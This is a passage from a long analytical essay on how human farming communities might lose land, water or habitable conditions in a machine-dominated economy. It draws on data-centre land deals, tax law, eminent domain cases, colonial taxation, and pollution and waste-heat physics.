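American farmers have recently faced a similar choice. In April 2025, a company offered a family in Mason County, Kentucky, $26 million for about half of their 1,200 acres. That was more than $43,000 an acre, while land in the area averaged about $6,000, according to BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers*. The family refused. One of them, Delsia Bare, told the company's representatives that "$26 million doesn't mean anything," according to Financial Express' *US Kentucky family turns down $26 million land deal*. Tim Grosser, a cattle farmer in the same area, turned down up to $35,000 an acre, then refused again when the company invited him to name his own price.

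Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old in Pennsylvania, rejected $15.7 million for his 261 acres, or about $60,000 an acre. Jacobs reports in *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land* that other owners have refused an $80 million bid in Wisconsin and bids of more than $120,000 an acre elsewhere.

Many others have sold. BGR notes that some of the Kentucky family's neighbours did. Jacobs reports that an investor in northern Virginia paid $615 million for less than 100 acres with permission for data centres, or over $6 million an acre, four years after it had sold for $57 million. Jacobs also reports that Amazon paid $270 million for land in Georgia that a developer had bought a year earlier for $4 million. Refusals are more newsworthy than ordinary sales, so we can't estimate from these reports what share of owners refuse.

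Developers are paying mainly for access to electricity. The Mason County project would use 2.2 gigawatts on about 2,000 acres, or 1.1 megawatts per acre. That is about 22 times what solar panels on the same ground could supply, so running the project on solar power alone would take roughly 44,000 acres. A remote community with no large power line or power station nearby has little to offer these buyers. Jacobs reports a projection that new data centres worldwide will need about 40,000 acres over five years. Even if all of that land were in the United States, it would equal about one acre in every 22,000 of American farmland. High offers for a few well-placed sites are therefore not evidence that machines are running out of land.

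High prices can still hurt owners who never sell. Indiana farmers have complained that rising land prices make it harder to expand, Financial Express reports. A growing community that needed eight more hectares a year would pay about $120,000 a year at $6,000 an acre, but about $860,000 at the price offered in Kentucky.

### An owner can refuse

The Kentucky family's refusal of $26 million has a large opportunity cost. Invested at 4%, the money would bring in just over $1 million a year. But the family doesn't have to pay that amount to anyone. They can keep farming the land as before, and a larger opportunity cost would not make their ownership any less secure.

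Owners who refuse to sell can keep their land even when its opportunity cost is high. They might still lose it if a government taxes or takes it, pollution ruins it, or someone seizes it by force, or they might change their minds and sell. A rising opportunity cost can make most of these more likely, because other people would gain more from the land. But each also depends on laws, politics or the owner's own wishes, so we can't predict from the value of its land how long a community will last.

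Refusing to sell may also do little to stop development. In Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land*, a landowner who wants to sell argues that a blocked $6.3 billion project will just move to neighbours who are willing. If he is right, an owner who refuses may still end up with a data centre next door.

If everyone respects a community's property rights, the most likely way for it to lose its land is that its members change their minds and sell. Suppose 100 people jointly own 40 acres. At $60,000 an acre, each would receive $24,000, too little to live on for long. At the northern Virginia price of about $6 million an acre, each would receive $2.4 million, enough for an income of $96,000 a year at 4%. If the community decided by majority vote, 51 members could approve the sale, and those who wanted to stay would also lose their home.

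The community also has to refuse more than once. If each generation had an 80% chance of turning down the best offer of its time, the chance that four generations in a row would do so would be 41%. Raudabaugh bound his successors by selling the development rights to his farm to a preservation programme for $1.9 million, about an eighth of what the developers had offered. He still owns the land and can sell it, but he and any later owner may use it only for agriculture.

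## Taxes, compulsory purchase and other lawful ways to lose land

Landowners have the right to use their land, keep others off it, sell it, leave it to their children and hold it for as long as they like. Each of these rights depends on neighbours, courts and officials honouring it, and the law makes exceptions to every one. A power company may run a line across a field against the owner's wishes, and a county may sell a farm to collect unpaid tax. Owners can't block these measures by appealing to their property rights, because the law that creates those rights also includes the exceptions.

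In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud notes that people already defend property and land taxes on the grounds that they move old people out of houses larger than they need and make room for families. He thinks the same taxes could be one way people lose their wealth in a machine-dominated economy.

### A farm with a tax bill and no income

Suppose a community owns 100 acres, sells nothing and owes a yearly tax of 1% of the land's market value. At $10,000 an acre, it owes $10,000 a year. If competition for sites pushes the price to $100,000 an acre, the tax rises to $100,000 a year, although the land grows no more food than before.

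At the lower price, the community could start selling crops to pay the tax. An acre of corn brings in about $720 a year before costs, so 14 acres would be enough. At the higher price it would need 139 acres, which is more than the 100 it has.

Selling land works better. The tax is 1% of the land's value, so selling 1% of the land each year would pay it at any price. After a century the community would have 37 acres left, slightly less than the 40 that 100 vegetarians with electric machines need. Selling a large piece at once and investing the money would preserve more land. If the community sold 20 acres for $2 million and earned 4% a year, it would receive $80,000 a year, exactly the tax on the other 80 acres. Each time the price of land doubled, the community would have to sell a tenth of its remaining acres. After six doublings land would cost $6.4 million an acre, about the northern Virginia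 price, and the community would still have 42 acres.

A community that starts with spare land and is willing to sell some of it can therefore survive a 1% tax. At 3%, though, the first sale would have to be 43 acres instead of 20. The community would also rely on outside investments, and it would still owe the tax if those failed.

A community that refuses both to pay its taxes and to sell can lose all its land. American counties add interest and penalties to unpaid property tax and can eventually sell the property. One Minnesota county sold an elderly woman's flat for $40,000 to settle a debt of about $15,000, and kept the difference. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that the owner must get back whatever the sale raises beyond the debt, but counties can still sell a home to collect the tax.

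### Four taxes on the same farm

The bill depends on what the government taxes. Suppose the farm also has houses and barns worth $1 million, and that each acre earns $250 a year as farmland, which makes it worth $5,000 to a farmer who wants a 5% return. The table compares four taxes using invented rates.

| Yearly tax | Land at $10,000 an acre | Land at $100,000 an acre |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the market value of land and buildings | $20,000 | $110,000 |
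| 2% of the market value of the land alone | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 1% of the land's farming value and of the buildings | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 1% of a price the owners name themselves, here twice the market value | $40,000 | $220,000 |

Many economists prefer the second tax. A tax on buildings discourages people from building, while a tax on land leaves the amount of land unchanged. *Optimal Taxation of Assets* (2021) describes a well-run land tax as a "lump-sum" tax, meaning that nothing the owner does changes its size. *The dynamic of a tax on land value* (2025) sets out the standard formula for how a tax on sales raises the price that buyers pay:

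rise in the buyer's price = tax × S/(S + D)

S and D measure how strongly sellers and buyers respond to prices. If they respond equally, each side bears half the tax. Nobody can make more land when its price rises, so S is zero for land and the owner bears the whole tax.

Landowners bear much of a new land tax on the day the government announces it, because buyers will pay less for a field that comes with a yearly bill. If an acre earns $5,000 a year in rent and investors want a 4% return, it sells for $125,000 without the tax and for $100,000 with a yearly tax of 1% of its price. A community that bought its land after the announcement would pay less at the start, which would partly make up for the yearly bills.

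Members of a withdrawn community can avoid income tax by earning nothing and most sales tax by buying almost nothing, but they cannot reduce a land tax by changing how they live. Economists like this feature of the tax, but it endangers the community. *Optimal Taxation of Assets* argues that if land could be valued without error, a tax could take its entire rental value without economic waste. Owning land under such a tax would be much like renting it from the government at the market rate. The Kentucky family, who could otherwise ignore the opportunity cost of their fields, would have to pay it every year.

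A land tax could still help a community if the government shared out the revenue equally. The United States has more than six acres per inhabitant, and a vegetarian community on 40 acres uses 0.4 acres per member. If its land were of average value per acre, the community would receive more than ten times what it paid in tax. Each person's share would shrink if digital minds also qualified.

According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), American assessors tend to overvalue cheap properties and undervalue expensive ones. The paper also criticises legal caps on assessments, because they limit how much of the tax burden can shift to owners whose property is undervalued. But such a cap would be very valuable to a community in the path of development. California's Proposition 13 generally limits increases in a property's taxable value to 2% a year until it is sold. At that rate, the farm's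 taxable value would take 116 years to rise tenfold.

The fourth tax would be the hardest on people who never want to sell. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed it in *Radical Markets* (2018) to stop owners from holding on to property that others could use better. Owners name their own price, pay tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that much, as *Unihedge* (2021) explains in describing a trading platform built on the idea. Under the other taxes, an owner who can pay may still refuse every buyer, but under this one, owners who want to keep their land must name a price higher than anyone will offer and pay tax on it. To be safe from the $26 million offer, the Kentucky family would have owed more than $260,000 a year at a rate of 1%, or more than $1.8 million at 7%, a rate that Posner and Weyl suggested.

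### Colonial hut taxes

Colonial governments in Africa used taxes to push self-sufficient farmers into paid work. *Taxation, Migration and the Creation of a Working Class in Kenya* (Tarus, 2005) describes how British officials introduced a tax of up to two rupees a year on every African dwelling in 1901 and raised the maximum to three rupees in 1903. In 1910 they added a poll tax on males aged 16 and over, to reach young men who had no dwelling of their own. Until 1910, people could pay their taxes in goods or labour instead of cash.

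Officials and company directors were open about the purpose of these taxes. In 1913 Henry Belfield, Kenya's governor, called taxation "the only possible method of compelling the native to leave his reserve" to look for work. According to an MP's question recorded in Hansard (1900), the British parliamentary record, Earl Grey, a director of the company that governed Rhodesia, had called for a £1 hut tax as an incentive to labour. He also wanted a separate tax on able-bodied men who couldn't show that they had worked for four months.

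The Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, had passed a similar measure, the Glen Grey Act, in 1894. Its prime minister, Cecil Rhodes, said in *The Glen Grey Speech* that he was rather glad the colony's labour question was connected with its "native question". His Act taxed African men but exempted those with certificates of work, as another MP noted in Hansard (1908). It also gave households small plots that passed to a single heir, which left younger sons without land. *Cecil Rhodes, the Glen Grey Act, and the labour question* (Thompson, 1991) considers how likely these land rules were to force people into employment.

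The taxes worked less well than their supporters hoped. Plantations near Malindi, on the Kenyan coast, paid some workers 12 rupees a month and others six rupees with food, so a man could earn the tax on one hut in a week or two and the tax gave him no reason to work all year. One settler wanted a poll tax of 15 or 20 rupees, but the official in charge of African affairs replied that heavier taxes would not bring more workers and might cause a revolution. A government commission heard 284 witnesses on the labour shortage in 1912 and 1913, and its minority report rejected taxation as a way to get more workers. The MP complained in 1908 that a poll tax of 20 shillings in Rhodesia was keeping away workers from neighbouring territories.

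Tarus concludes that taxation did not fully succeed in driving Kenyans into wage labour. Settlers also took farmland, officials confiscated livestock and imposed forced labour, and from 1920 African men had to wear an identity pass around their necks. Some young men took wage work willingly, because wages bought cattle and blankets and made them independent of their elders. By 1923 the labour shortage had eased, and Kenya had a class of people who lived entirely on wages. Taxes alone had a weak effect, but together with the loss of land they helped end self-sufficiency for many families within about 20 years.

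A similar tax could do more harm in a machine-dominated economy. The colonial government wanted farmers' labour, so they could always find some job to earn the money. If nobody wants to hire people, subsistence farmers have no way to earn the money for a tax payable only in money, and they lose their land. A government could prevent this by accepting payment in grain, as Kenya's did before 1910.

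### Compulsory purchase

A community that pays all its taxes can still lose its land through compulsory purchase, in which a government takes private property and pays for it. In the United States this is called eminent domain, and the Constitution permits it only for "public use" and with "just compensation".

In 2000, the city of New London, Connecticut, approved a plan to redevelop 90 acres beside a new Pfizer research centre with a hotel, offices, homes and a marina. Most owners sold, but nine refused. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since she was born there in 1918. Nobody claimed that the houses were in poor condition. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city by five votes to four.

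The majority agreed that a city may not take land from one private owner simply to benefit another. But they counted new jobs and higher tax revenue as a public purpose, even if private companies would use most of the land. They also declined to require that the benefits be reasonably certain. U.S. Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in dissent that "nearly all real property is susceptible to condemnation on the Court's theory." New London got few of the expected benefits. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving, and the land where the houses had stood lay empty for years.

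This reasoning could put a withdrawn community at risk. A data centre pays far more tax than a vegetable farm, so a city could claim that replacing the farm with a data centre serves a public purpose. The claim would get stronger as the land became more valuable to outsiders. The city would still need a plan that served the public and did not merely favour one company.

Compensation is normally the market value, which leaves out what the land means to its owner, so a family that would refuse any price receives the same as a neighbour who was about to sell. American courts also generally exclude any rise in value that the project itself caused, so a farmer could receive much less through compulsory purchase than a developer had offered. A community that lives from its land would need the money mainly to buy another farm. The market value should buy a similar one nearby, but it won't replace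 an orchard that took 20 years to grow.

*Kelo* outraged many Americans, and more than 40 states changed their laws. Florida banned takings for economic development even in run-down areas, and Michigan now pays at least 125% of market value for a person's main home. Many other states still allow takings in "blighted" areas and define blight so broadly that the change has little effect. The new laws also generally left public utilities free to take land for power lines.

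### Power lines for data centres

Most recent disputes involve strips of land rather than whole farms. Thubron's *Refuse a data center transmission line on your property* summarises an article by the law professor Aaron Walayat, who explains that states can lend their power of compulsory purchase to regulated utilities. The utility usually takes an easement, a permanent right to use part of someone's land. Courts in South Dakota and Vermont have allowed such takings where the wider public also benefited. Mississippi's Supreme Court ruled against a line that would have crossed the state without supplying customers there.

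In Washington State, Grant County's public utility wants to bring more electricity to Quincy, a town with dozens of data-centre buildings. The most disputed line crosses 112 properties, 34 of them with homes. According to Kim, in *WA utility can take land for data center power lines, judge rules*, a judge ruled in August 2026 that the utility could take the land of nine owners who had refused. The owners argued that the utility had ignored the required steps for negotiation and appraisal. The judge said that even if this were true, it would not invalidate the taking. The owners have appealed.

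The utility generally offers 25% or 40% of the market value of the strip, because the owners keep the title. It offered one family $2,415 to use a third of an acre of their front lawn. Two other possible routes would have affected fewer than ten homes but needed more permits. According to The Spokesman-Review's *WA homeowners, farmers say their land is being stolen for data centers*, the utility also considered public land and protected habitats, but concluded that taking private property would be quickest.

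In Louisiana, the power company Entergy sued the owners of 14 tracts in October 2026 to make way for a 58-mile line that will help power a Meta data centre, according to WWNO's *Entergy says Meta power lines serve ‘public purpose’ in Lincoln Parish* (2026). Entergy says the line will also make the local grid more reliable. The owners would keep their land, but Entergy could cut down trees and forbid houses, barns, ponds and wells that might interfere with the line. It also wants the owners to pay its costs for the court case.

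Landowners may have to let outsiders onto their land even before a project is approved. In Maryland, the company PSEG wants to build a 67-mile power line, mainly because data centres need more power. It can't get approval without surveying the land, and many owners refused to let it in. According to Condon, in *Landowners petition U.S. Supreme Court in Piedmont power line case*, a federal appeals court upheld the company's access because PSEG "likely" had the power of compulsory purchase, and 60 owners asked the US Supreme Court in November 2026 to review the decision. By then the surveys were almost complete, so a victory would come too late to keep the surveyors out.

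The planned strip in Maryland is 150 feet wide, according to Victoria (2026), in *Joanne Frederick Bought Back the Freeland Farm*. A strip that wide across the middle of a square 40-acre farm would cover 4.5 acres, or 11% of the land. A community could usually still grow vegetables on the strip, but would lose any firewood trees there and might have to move its well. It would probably survive one such line, but might not have land to spare for a second.

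Some projects take homes as well. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026) reports that Georgia Power needs more than 300 parcels, some of them residential, for a new power line. A leaked Ohio bill would let more companies use compulsory purchase, and legal experts have warned that it could cover land for data centres themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Ohio bill could allow AI data center companies to seize private land*.

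But owners sometimes win. *A Judge Questioned Alabama Power's Route Across a Shelby County Landowner's Property* (Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Alabama judge temporarily barred a utility from more than 400 acres. The utility had raised its offer from $80,000 to $194,000, but the owner received the final letters only after the utility had started proceedings. The judge also noted that the company had planned its route without considering how the land might be used. The planned power line is meant to relieve the wider grid, so the case isn't specifically about data centres. Local governments can also use compulsory purchase against developers. Nashville's council approved taking a site next to a zoo to stop a $700 million data centre, Tom's Hardware reports.

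These cases show that owners who refuse can delay a line and raise its cost, but a determined utility with a public purpose usually gets the strip of land it needs. They are weaker evidence that governments would clear whole communities, which would be far more expensive and unpopular. All of them also come from an economy in which landowners vote and judges are human, so they may not carry over to a machine-dominated one.

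### Laws aimed at communal owners

Governments have also restricted land purchases by particular groups. The Canadian province of Alberta banned land sales to Hutterites in 1942, at first as a wartime measure. Its Communal Property Act of 1947 then limited each new colony to 6,400 acres and required it to be at least 40 miles from existing colonies. Neighbours had complained that the colonies were buying up farmland and keeping apart from local life. In 1969, Canada's Supreme Court upheld the Act, ruling that it was a law about land rather than religion.

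The acreage limit would not constrain a commune of 100, which needs at most a few hundred acres. The distance rule was much more restrictive, because at that spacing Alberta's roughly 50 million acres of farmland have room for only about 60 colonies. The province has well over 100 today. Such a rule takes nothing from existing owners, but it could stop a community whose population doubles every 20 years from settling its children nearby. Some Hutterites founded colonies in Saskatchewan and Montana instead, and Alberta repealed the Act in 1973. Leaving worked because other places would take them, and it would not help if every government had the same rule.

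The United States went much further with Native American land. Many tribes held their reservations in common. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide a reservation into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and open the "surplus" to settlers. Supporters said private ownership would turn Native Americans into independent farmers.

As a safeguard, the Act had the government hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it. In 1906 Congress let officials end this protection early for owners they considered competent. Many of these owners had little cash, and they sold their plots or lost them to debts and unpaid taxes. Between 1887 and 1934, Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million. About 60 million of the lost acres were surplus land, and about 27 million were plots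 already assigned to individuals.

Treaties did not prevent this. One promised the Kiowa and Comanche that they would lose no more land unless three-quarters of their adult men agreed. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the promise. Wiblin's hope that people will secure a permanent share of the Earth faces the same difficulty, because a much stronger party can break its promises unless someone else can enforce them.

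### How well the legal defences work

Communities can protect themselves in several ways, but no single method covers every danger.

| Defence | Against high taxes | Against a sale by members | Against compulsory purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on farming value | Strong | None | None |
| Land trust | Only if exempt from tax | Strong | None |
| Conservation easement | Usually strong | Partial | Weak |
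| Land that nobody may sell | Depends on the law | Strong | Depends on the law |

*Taxing farms at their farming value* solves the problem in the first example, and every American state offers some version of it. But the rules are written for farmers who sell what they grow. New Jersey, for instance, requires at least five acres and $1,000 a year in sales from the first five acres. To qualify, a community would have to sell some of its harvest instead of eating it all. A legislature short of money could also end the tax break by an ordinary vote.

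A *trust* can own the land on the members' behalf, under rules that forbid a sale. This would stop the 51 members who want to sell from outvoting the other 49. It also removes a risk of ordinary shared ownership, in which any co-owner can ask a court to divide the property or order a sale. A developer who bought a departing member's share could do the same. When a trust owns the land, a member's death need not trigger inheritance tax, which could otherwise force a sale. The trust still has to pay property tax unless it is exempt, for example as a charity.

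Under a *conservation easement*, such as the one on Raudabaugh's farm in Pennsylvania, the owner permanently gives up the right to build. If an easement lowered the market price from $100,000 to $6,000 an acre, a 1% tax on 100 acres would fall from $100,000 a year to $6,000. Members would also have less reason to sell. But governments can usually still take the land, and would owe the owner less for it. If the Grant County case is typical, an easement that protects wildlife may do more to discourage a utility, because a route through protected habitat takes longer to approve.

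*Land that nobody may sell* gives the firmest protection against members' own decisions. Since 1934, Native Americans' remaining trust land has been free of state property tax, and its owners can't sell it without federal approval. But land that can't easily be sold or divided may end up with more owners each generation. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. The tract earned $1,080 a year and cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year to administer. A community that owned its land as a single body would avoid this problem because its members would have no individual shares to pass on.

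Governments can also lift bans on selling land. After its revolution, Mexico gave large areas of land to farming communities called *ejidos*, whose members could use it but not sell it. A 1992 constitutional amendment let members convert their plots to private property. More than 30 years later, most of that land still belongs to ejidos, so many communities have kept their land without the ban. But their members could also earn wages elsewhere, and land in most of rural Mexico never became as valuable as a data-centre site.

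## Pollution, water and heat from the surrounding economy

A community that pays its taxes, refuses every offer and keeps all its land can still lose the ability to live there. Its crops need water and a certain range of temperatures, its wells may draw on groundwater that lies mostly under other people's land, and its members breathe air from upwind. Outsiders can change the water, temperature and air without wanting the land or intending harm.

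### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that machines can work in a much wider range of conditions than people can survive in. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperature, air pressure and radiation within certain limits. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. If AI systems transformed the Earth without regard for these human needs, it would probably become deadly to people, just as a planet picked at random would be.

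As with the five conditions for survival, one failure is enough to end a community, so small risks add up. With twenty independent risks of 3% each, the chance of at least one failure is 46%. Critch and Krueger add that changes that are harmless at first can become deadly if they continue long enough.

Critch and Krueger make this argument about "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that transforms the whole Earth in ways people can't stop or reverse. A machine-dominated economy might not fit that description. If people could still shut down a polluting factory, the argument would apply only weakly. But they also give an example closer to an economy, in which half of all people suddenly think a thousand times faster. If the industries that sped up most were polluting ones, they could rapidly destroy the environment, although nobody's goals had changed.

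The comparison with a random planet is the weakest part of Critch and Krueger's argument. A machine-dominated economy would grow out of one that people built for themselves, so conditions would start well within the limits of what people can survive. Critch and Krueger accept that people could survive if the technology's creators took enough care to stay within those limits, but they don't estimate how much care is enough. Their argument is most convincing for side effects that don't harm the people or machines causing them.

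### How much heat the Earth can take

Waste heat is one such side effect, and no technology can eliminate it. A computer turns all the electricity it uses into heat, and nearly everything else that uses energy eventually does the same. As Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, explain, heat from fossil fuels and nuclear reactions adds to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun. The planet warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. In their simple model, the new surface temperature is

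T = T₀ × (1 + q)^(1/4)

T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C), and q is waste heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Nearly all of it came from sources other than solar panels. Starting from about 20 terawatts, energy use would have to grow sixtyfold, or just under six doublings, to add heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight. The formula gives a warming of 0.7 °C for that increase. Melting ice and extra water vapour could more than double this figure.

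The table continues the calculation. Its last column assumes that energy use grows tenfold each century, or 2.3% a year.

| Doublings | Non-solar energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 0 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1.1% | 0.8 °C | 180 |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8.5% | 6 °C | 270 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 12 °C | 300 |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 40 °C | 360 |

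Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6 °C could cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people. At about 42 °C, the planet could begin to lose its water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets its limit at the boiling point of water, but a farming community would starve long before the Earth became that hot.

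Waste heat is a very small problem today. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) puts the present warming from it at 0.012 °C, far less than that from greenhouse gases. The physicist Thomas Murphy considers centuries of further growth absurd. In *Limits to economic growth*, he calculates that the Earth would reach boiling point in just over 400 years at 2.3% growth, and argues that growth must therefore stop. He points out that past growth depended on a rising human population and fossil fuels, and that it has already slowed.

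These reasons are less reassuring in a machine-dominated economy. Machines could keep multiplying after the human population stopped growing, and nuclear fusion might replace fossil fuels. If energy use doubled every year, the first six doublings would take six years instead of 180.

Efficiency would delay the warming, but not by much. Murphy notes that energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year and the world economy by 3%. At those rates, energy use doubles six times while the economy doubles nine times, so the ten economic doublings Duvenaud has in mind would be enough to add 1%. Machines would have little reason of their own to stop there. Liquid-cooled computers can already be cooled with water at about 45 °C, so 12 °C of warming would raise their cooling costs but not make them unusable.

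Much of the sunlight that hits solar panels on the ground would have become heat anyway, so the panels add heat only if they reflect less light than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add up to 30% as much heat as fuel supplying the same power, and that real panels would add more.

Suppose a solar panel reflects 10% of the sunlight that hits it and turns 20% into electricity. On a dark field that reflects 15%, it adds a quarter of a unit of heat for each unit of electricity. On pale desert that reflects 35%, it adds 1.25 units. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three units. A solar-powered economy could therefore grow further than a nuclear-powered one before it overheated the Earth, though it would compete more directly with farms for land. Computers in orbit would release their heat into space and would not compete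 with farms for land, but power beamed down from orbit would warm the Earth much as nuclear power does.

Waste heat is also concentrated where people use energy. In 2005 it averaged 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide but 0.68 over western Europe, according to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a web page from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR. Flanner's *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009) found no significant continental-scale warming from levels at the time or those projected for 2040, but warming of 0.4 to 0.9 °C in one scenario for 2100. A community in an industrial region could therefore feel the effect well before the global average became worrying.

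### Air pollution near data centres

The clearest measurements of harm near a data centre come from Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Gas turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, supply its power. Mississippi lets them run as temporary equipment, without the permits a power plant would need.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and contributes to smog. From April to July 2026, the amount above the area within 5 km of the turbines rose by about half, after allowing for changes in the surrounding area. No other urban location among the 656 compared showed as unusual an increase in any year since 2020. The increase grew as more turbines arrived and extended downwind. To cause it, the two nearest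 power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. The satellites measured the gas, but the death estimate comes from a model, and it nearly doubles under a different assumption about how pollution affects health. The estimate also leaves out some health effects, such as childhood asthma.

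Pollution on this scale would not end a community. Even if all 4.4 deaths occurred among people in the affected area, a community of 100 there would lose one person to it about every 260 years. Once sulphur dioxide and soot are included, the turbines cause about as much health damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, because the grid still burns coal.

The incentives are the more worrying part of this case. Equipment called selective catalytic reduction removes most nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, and fitting it to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the deaths. The health benefits would be worth about 1.5 times the cost over a new turbine's 30-year life, but less than a fifth of the cost over a single year at one site. If Mississippi counted only the benefits to its own residents, they would cover less than a third of the cost over 30 years. Leaving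 the equipment off can therefore look reasonable to whoever makes the decision, even though people downwind bear most of the harm.

Whether xAI broke the law is still in dispute. By July 2026 the company had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal clean air permits, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and environmental lawyers sued, arguing that the turbines needed permits. The company and Mississippi's regulators say the turbines are exempt because they are mobile and will stay for less than a year.

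A judge has refused to dismiss the case, but that doesn't settle who is right. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an allegation that the site emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Qiang and colleagues' estimate for April to July 2026 is equivalent to about 1,900 tonnes a year, though the number of turbines was still growing.

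Most data centres draw their power from the grid, so they pollute less on site. Testing the backup diesel generators at a single large data centre can release up to 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). That is less than 1% of the estimate for the Southaven turbines.

### Heat, noise, water and electricity prices

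A widely reported claim about heat is much less certain. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers led by the University of Cambridge found that land around more than 6,000 data centres had warmed by an average of about 2 °C, and that the effect could reach 6.2 miles. The study had not been peer reviewed, and the industry research body Uptime Institute notes that it only implies that cooling systems caused the warming.

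Waste heat could hardly explain an effect so far away. The heat from a 50-megawatt data centre, spread over a circle of that radius, adds only 0.16 watts per square metre, less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs on average. New roofs and roads may explain more of the warming, because they get hotter than the plants they replace. The satellites measured the temperature of the ground, and *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) warns against treating such readings as a guide to the heat people experience.

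Residents near some data centres also hear a constant hum from the cooling equipment. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) lists measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in nearby communities. The World Health Organization recommends keeping road traffic noise below 45 decibels at night. Long exposure to noise can disturb sleep and may harm the heart, but the evidence about data centres comes from a few sites.

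Water could matter more to a farming community than any of these, and the effect depends on the cooling system. Evaporating a cubic metre of water removes about 0.7 megawatt-hours of heat. A 100-megawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore use about 1.3 million cubic metres a year, roughly 30 times what 100 people need to supply their homes and irrigate 14 hectares. A closed system that recirculates its water uses far less but usually needs more electricity. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid conclude that the pressure on water supplies varies by region, so a data centre may do no harm beside a large river but dry up wells over a small aquifer.

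It is often hard to prove who caused a water shortage. A couple in Newton County, Georgia, say their well began to fail after Meta started building a data centre about 1,000 feet away. Meta commissioned a study and says its site is unlikely to have affected their groundwater. Even proof may not help. In Texas, landowners can generally pump as much groundwater as they like, even if a neighbour's well runs dry, so a community there could lose the water beneath its own fields and have no legal claim.

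Data centres have also raised electricity costs in some places. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to existing and expected data centres, or about $140 for each person the grid serves. But new customers can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because they help pay its fixed costs. A community with its own panels and batteries would avoid these increases, although it might pay more for replacement parts.

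### Why rich countries became cleaner

Rich countries have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution while their economies grew. American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy nearly quadrupled. Countries have also cooperated on global dangers. Critch and Krueger cite the 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reached only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. If a machine-dominated economy kept the same pollution laws, it might pollute less than today's, since it would have more money and better technology to comply with them.

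Lawsuits can work too. According to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1, an earlier data centre in Memphis, only after lawyers for the NAACP gave notice that they would sue. The company then expanded its use of temporary turbines across the state line.

Cheap clean technology needs less political support, because companies adopt it to save money. Clean power was the largest source of new energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*. But fossil fuels still supplied 86% of primary energy, and coal use reached a record. Clean sources can grow quickly without replacing dirty ones if total demand also grows. Companies also save no money by fitting catalytic reduction to a turbine, so they will usually do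 it only if required to.

Whether these protections would survive depends partly on why governments adopted them. A government that needs workers may still fail to protect them. The Soviet Union needed its workers, yet it diverted so much river water to cotton fields that the Aral Sea largely dried up, ruining the fishing towns on its shores. Elections are not essential either, since China cut its fine-particle pollution by about 40% between 2013 and 2021. But its government had to consider public anger and the health of a workforce it relied on.

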